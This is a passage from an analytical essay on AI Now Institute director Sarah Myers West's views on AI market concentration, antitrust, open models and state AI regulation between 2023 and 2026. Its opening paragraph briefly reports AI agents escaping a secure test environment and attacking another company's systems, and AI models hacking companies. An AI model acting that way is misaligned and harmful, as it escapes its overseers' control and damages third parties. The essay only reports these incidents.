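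Castro also wrote that researchers had demonstrated pieces of this chain "in controlled settings", but by then some had appeared outside them too. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists the year's incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a secure test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In September Google announced that Gemini models had hacked three companies in May. None of this comes near extinction, but West told Lovely around the end of 2023 that she had seen no convincing evidence of AI systems becoming more autonomous, and such evidence now exists.

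Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in an essay that September, warning that AI "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". According to Millar's summary of the essay, Amodei also thinks that AI's aims already differ enough from those its makers intended to cause catastrophic damage, but that AI is not yet quite capable enough to cause it. If he is right, there is some reason to put present harms first for now, but the risk of catastrophe will grow as the models improve.

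The best replies come from West's colleagues. Boyan Milanov, a research scientist at AI Now, told The New York Times in October that the companies were responsible for failing to follow standard cybersecurity protocols. According to the AI Now Institute's summary, Khlaaf told WIRED in November that extinction claims were unsubstantiated and that risk assessment was already a field with rigorous standards and methods. Both can accept that the incidents happened. In their view, a company whose agents escape from a test has been careless, and regulators can deal with that without settling any question about superintelligence.

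This is a good answer to Hubinger's percentage, which no such method produced, but a weaker one to the argument about reversibility, because established risk assessment also covers disasters that have never happened. Before a nuclear plant opens, engineers must estimate the chance of a meltdown, which they do from the failure rates of pumps and valves. By that standard, Anthropic would have to show that its models were safe before it built more powerful ones, and Amodei's own warning suggests that this would be hard.

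Kak also argued for early action after Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay at least $12 billion over claims that it had designed addictive products it knew were harmful to children. She told Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026) that society could not rely on fines "after harms have already transpired" and needed rules first.

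## What does she want done, and how did her emphasis change?

In 2023 West wanted competition authorities to act before a few companies had captured the market for AI. She argued this in a Financial Times article, *Competition authorities need to move fast and break up AI*, to which Kak contributed. She wrote that regulators had missed many chances to stop the technology industry from becoming so concentrated, but could still step in early on generative AI.

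An MIT Technology Review article excerpted by the AI Now Institute reports that West saw the start of a new hype cycle as an opening for lawmakers. She usually blames hype for helping incumbents, but it also draws politicians' attention to an industry while the market is still unsettled. Regulators had given her further grounds for optimism. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, had warned that incumbents often "panic" at such moments and break the law to keep rivals out, and agencies in several countries had raised concerns about cloud computing, the rented computing power on which most AI developers depend.

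One of her examples was less encouraging than she made it sound. She cited the FTC's challenge to Meta's purchase of Within, a virtual reality studio, as a sign that the agency was willing to intervene early. A judge had refused to block the purchase a few months earlier, and the FTC had dropped the case. Persuading a court that a merger will damage competition is hard when the market barely exists yet.

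### Pillars and chokepoints

This Machine Kills describes data, computing power and geopolitical position as both "core pillars" and "core chokepoints" of corporate control. The idea is that others can put pressure on a company through whatever its dominance depends on.

Data is the simplest case. A company that runs a search engine can refuse to share its data with rivals. West wanted authorities to start with Microsoft, which had just moved to limit the data that competing chatbot search engines could use.

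West wanted "structural interventions" in the cloud computing market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere all had contracts with the three largest cloud companies, and some of those companies were also competing with their customers. Amazon, for example, was launching Bedrock, a service where it would sell its own Titan models alongside other developers' models. A conduct rule would require Amazon to treat those developers fairly, and someone would have to keep checking that it did. A structural remedy could make Amazon choose between running the marketplace and selling in it. In her article, West calls for regulators to "break things up" but doesn't specify which businesses they should separate.

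Competition authorities can do much less about the geopolitical advantage, which comes from the arms race argument. Only politicians can decide to stop accepting that argument, so even by her 2023 analysis, antitrust cases would not be enough.

She also wanted some uses of AI banned. According to the AI Now Institute, the news site Coda quoted her in November 2023 as saying that the public should be able to reject a kind of AI, "period", because it is too harmful. Antitrust action can't achieve that, and a more competitive market might even supply a harmful product more cheaply.

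### Why open models did not reassure her

Meta's answer to concentration, by contrast, was to give its models away. In September 2023 Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that it was better to develop AI openly than to leave it to "a handful of companies". West discussed his testimony two months later on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, and the DAIR Institute's transcript records her reply.

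She pointed to LeCun's remark that an open model "creates an industry standard" and took this to be Meta's real aim. She cited PyTorch, a free code library for building AI systems, as a precedent. Meta had spun it off, but West said Meta's developers still made the decisions and that whatever people built with it worked with Meta's own systems. If LLaMA, Meta's language model, became a standard in the same way, outsiders would be doing product development for Meta "at the edges". They would also find it harder to imagine AI built differently.

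Her fellow guest, Andreas Liesenfeld of Radboud University, doubted that LLaMA 2 deserved the label at all. The model came almost last for openness in his survey of more than 30 text generators. He said Meta had released a finished model without what anyone would need to rebuild it.

West also disputed LeCun's claim that openness makes software safer because more people can test it. She cited Heartbleed, a serious flaw in open source encryption software that much of the web relied on. Anyone could inspect the code, but large companies that used it had not paid enough for people to check it.

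She concluded that open source was "almost like a red herring" in policy debates. Companies on both sides were lobbying against any duty to disclose or document their data, and she thought the law should require documentation. She was also wary of voluntary transparency scores. Stanford researchers had just rated ten companies on 100 indicators, and West worried that such a broad survey had to rely on what the companies chose to reveal.

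Later events support only part of this. OpenAI adopted PyTorch in 2020 and has not obviously become dependent on Meta, so controlling a standard may bring less power than West supposed. LLaMA also lost ground. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that nearly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time, and many developers began building on it. West's broader point about resources is better supported, because running a large open model for many users still requires many chips, usually rented from a cloud company.

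### The agenda in 2025

In 2024 West began to put more weight on who decides what AI is for. She wrote in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, part of a collection by the think tank New America, that a few firms controlled the resources for AI and had also "set the trajectory" of its development. NBC News quoted her as saying she wanted innovation, but with its scope decided "beyond the incentive structures of these giant companies". The AI Now Institute listed that quotation in November 2024 on a page headed by its *How to Remedy Google's Search Monopoly*.

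By 2025 she was asking whether AI belonged at the centre of the discussion. She told Computer Says Maybe that people constantly ask critics "what about the positives?" She preferred to answer by describing the society she wanted, with a working economy, healthcare, childcare and a sustainable environment. She said AI might have a part in it, but a "quite marginal" one.

That answer keeps the industry from setting the terms of the debate. It also depends on AI staying marginal to things like healthcare. If AI could do much of a hospital's diagnostic work, people campaigning for better healthcare would need a view on how to use it, whoever owned it.

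The People's AI Action Plan was meant to turn this outlook into a programme. West described it to Hendrix in general terms, as putting "the needs of everyday people ahead of corporate profits", but was more specific when she criticised President Trump's plan. She objected first to the people behind it, naming as its authors the venture capitalist David Sacks; Michael Kratsios, a former executive at the defence-focused company Scale AI; and Russell Vought, whom she linked to the conservative programme Project 2025. The published plan carries the names of Sacks, Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. But her point doesn't depend on Vought, since Sacks and Kratsios did come from the technology industry.

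She called the plan's offer of retraining "a feint at economic populism". She wanted workers to decide whether employers introduce AI and on what conditions. Her model was Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, which she had described on Computer Says Maybe. The group brings engineers and warehouse workers together to press Amazon on climate and workplace rights.

Hendrix said one problem with relying on workers is that unions disagree about AI. The American Federation of Teachers had just partnered with AI companies, and construction unions were keen to build data centres. Maia Woluchem and Ryan Gerety responded, but neither explained what should happen when one union's members want a project that another union opposes.

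West's argument about data centres was partly about tax. She said that local officials were getting a "raw deal", because federal cuts to education and healthcare had left holes in their budgets just as companies arrived offering investment. She wanted communities to ask what they got in return for tax breaks, and companies to pay more tax so that officials weren't so desperate. Gerety said that officials in a stronger position could let a company use the electricity on condition that it paid for grid upgrades and new renewable energy, but a town can only set such terms if it can afford to turn the company away.

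This part of the agenda has proved popular. According to the AI Now Institute, Sophie Song, its data centre policy fellow, joined a discussion titled "Americans vote down data centers, AI and oligarchy" after the November 2026 midterms. Voters had opposed data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject.

### Did the moratorium come back?

In July 2025 West feared "a revival of this ludicrous proposition back in Congress again in the fall" unless people pushed back hard. By November Republican leaders were indeed trying to attach a measure overriding state AI laws to the annual defence bill. They failed, and Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) counted it as the White House's second major defeat in Congress on the issue that year.

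StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* reported that Trump was already planning an executive order with the same aim as the moratorium. He signed it that December. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the order, notes that it directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws. The order also threatened some of the states' broadband funding, which bears out West's warning in July that the administration might threaten more than their AI funding.

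The order was narrower than the original moratorium. Officials were to draft a law for Congress that would leave alone state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026). States could therefore go on setting conditions for data centres, which mattered to her.

The White House published its proposal on 20 March 2026 and asked Congress to pass it by the end of the year, according to Proskauer's *State AI Laws*. The proposal would override state laws on developers' liability and create no new federal regulator. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the technology industry praised it but that a lack of consensus could doom it. West had predicted the idea's persistence more accurately than its chances of passing, because Congress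 had proved much less willing than the White House to override the states.

### From regulators to organised publics?

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main opponent | Microsoft, Google and Amazon | The same companies, together with the White House | "Oligarchs", in The Nation's description |
| Main arena | Competition authorities | States, workplaces and towns with planned data centres | Congress, broadcast media and public meetings |
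| Preferred remedy | Early antitrust action and structural change in the cloud market | State laws, worker organising and scrutiny of tax breaks | More democratic control of AI |
| Intended audience | Regulators and policymakers | Campaigners, unions and state legislators | Senators and the general public |

One could read her change in emphasis as a move from market power that regulators check to a political alliance of state and industry that organised citizens must check, and this describes the change in her tactics fairly well. On Computer Says Maybe, she said the 2025 report took the 2023 argument "a few steps further down the line", and that people could now easily talk about "tech oligarchy" as a political and cultural problem as well as an economic one. She told Hendrix that the government was rubber-stamping the corporate interest "as the national interest".

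Her diagnosis changed less. The AI Now Institute's *Executive Summary* of *Artificial Power* refers back to the 2023 report and still focuses on the power of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. The 2023 report also proposed organising alongside policy and regulation, according to This Machine Kills, and treated geopolitics as a source of corporate power.

Federal politics had changed more than West's views. In 2023 she could appeal to an FTC chair who agreed with her. Under Trump's plan, the FTC was to revisit investigations and orders that might "unduly burden AI innovation", so by 2025 the agency was a poor place to take her case. She had also lost confidence in publicity. She told Computer Says Maybe that in 2018 a front-page New York Times story could change how policymakers and executives behaved, but that the media had since become too fragmented for that. Her strategy came to rely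 more on people who could apply pressure themselves, such as workers and state legislators.

West has both praised and criticised the Biden administration's approach to AI. When Biden signed his executive order on AI in 2023, she praised him for setting the tone on labour, civil rights, privacy and competition. In 2025 she traced the government's service to the industry partly to his administration. She cited a remark by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, that the government needed to be a better customer for AI companies, and she agreed when Hendrix added Biden's national security memorandum on AI. She wasn't contradicting herself, because the memorandum came out a year after the order she had praised. But it does mean that one part of the government was courting the companies while Khan's FTC was going after them.

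"The state" is also too broad a name for her opponent. Republicans such as Senator Marsha Blackburn led the Senate's near-unanimous rejection of the moratorium. In *How Trump may be changing his stance on AI regulation*, Shivaram (2026) noted in May that the administration's rhetoric, which had put innovation before regulation, was shifting. By September, lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development, according to McDaniel (2026) in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*. West's AI Now Institute also relies on public officials, and its *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI* urges state legislators to defend their powers. She wants public pressure mostly to make some part of government act.

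Her 2026 appearances combined the two approaches. In May, Smucker, Regunberg and DaSilva, who hosted her episode for The Nation, advertised it as an account of how AI consolidates power among a few oligarchs and "how that's not how it needs to be". In October she discussed regulation on C-SPAN, and eleven days later AI Now co-hosted a People's AI Assembly in New York. At the assembly, Mayor Zohran Mamdani backed a large expansion of New York's data centre moratorium. The crowd also cheered Lina Khan, the regulator West had been counting on in 2023.

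### Does regulation help innovation or hinder it?

On Computer Says Maybe, West called the idea that regulation harms innovation "simply like a false claim" and said evidence had shown this. Jennifer Huddleston, her opponent on C-SPAN, has argued roughly the opposite for years. In August 2025 the government asked for examples of state laws that hurt the national economy. *Comments of Jennifer Huddleston in response to Request for Information* (2025), her reply the next month, discusses laws on privacy, AI and online speech.

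She objects to a patchwork of state laws first because they follow different models, so a business that complies with one may still break another. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) quotes her on privacy, where more than 20 states have comprehensive laws, and adds that small firms suffer most. A company with a hundred million users can spread its legal costs across them, but a start-up can't. Patrick McLaughlin, in the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)*, compares the result to the tollbooths on the Rhine in medieval Germany, where each stop added a delay.

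Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the state laws West defends could strengthen the companies she opposes, and suggests that people who fear Big Tech should ask why Anthropic is calling for regulation. But the industry's behaviour mostly suggests otherwise. Technology companies praised the White House proposal to override state laws, which would be odd if those laws were protecting them from competition.

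Colorado offers better evidence for Huddleston's side. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer told Congress that the state's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had asked it to override state AI laws, including Colorado's own, and that Colorado's legislators had delayed their law because of its cost and confusing provisions.

Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* replies that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs have coped with local rules. These are awkward examples, because federal agencies set the main safety standards for cars and approve new drugs. Hemphill's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026* quotes a stronger reply from Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University, who says that uncertainty harms innovation more than complicated rules do. By that standard, the campaign against state laws also harms innovation,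 because companies can't tell which laws will survive.

Research on earlier regulation doesn't support the sweeping version of West's claim. The European Union's privacy law, which took effect in 2018, was supposed to restrain large technology companies, but it helped them, at least at first. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that in the week after the law took effect, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15%. Websites tended to drop the smaller suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated.

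Other research supports her on antitrust. In 1956 the US government settled a case against the telephone monopoly Bell by making it license its existing patents for free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues (2020) found that this produced a lasting increase in innovation outside telecommunications but had no effect within the industry, where Bell could still shut competitors out. Access to a monopolist's technology was not enough while the monopolist still controlled the market, which is very close to what West said about Meta's open models.

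The two findings fit an argument in Tech Policy Press' *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate* that regulating AI without tackling monopoly could put smaller companies out of business, but that regulation would work better alongside antitrust action. West's best answer to Huddleston is therefore her 2023 programme, which featured less in her 2025 interviews. Kak conceded part of Huddleston's point when she said on Computer Says Maybe that "not any regulation is going to be good". Huddleston's side has moved too. After the midterms, her Cato colleague Londono (2026) called for light regulation that deals with the public's main concerns in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, where Cato might once have asked for none.

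A last objection is that large models may need large companies, so breaking up the companies would make AI worse or more expensive. West has come close to accepting the premise. In AI Now Institute's *How Big Tech Is Co-opting the Rising Stars of Artificial Intelligence*, she says any developer working at scale depends on resources held by a few firms, and "there really isn't a path out of it". But in AI Now Institute's *What If Tech Execs Don't Really Need All These Data Centers*, she says there are "many different ways of building AI", some of which use less power. She thinks the industry settled on very large models because cloud companies, which could best afford them, had dominated AI research for a decade.

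She may be right about the history, but very large models have also kept improving, which gives companies a good reason to build them regardless of who benefits. Her 2023 remedy can survive this objection, because economies of scale are a reason not to split a large data centre into ten small ones, but a much weaker reason to let its owner sell models that compete with its customers' models.
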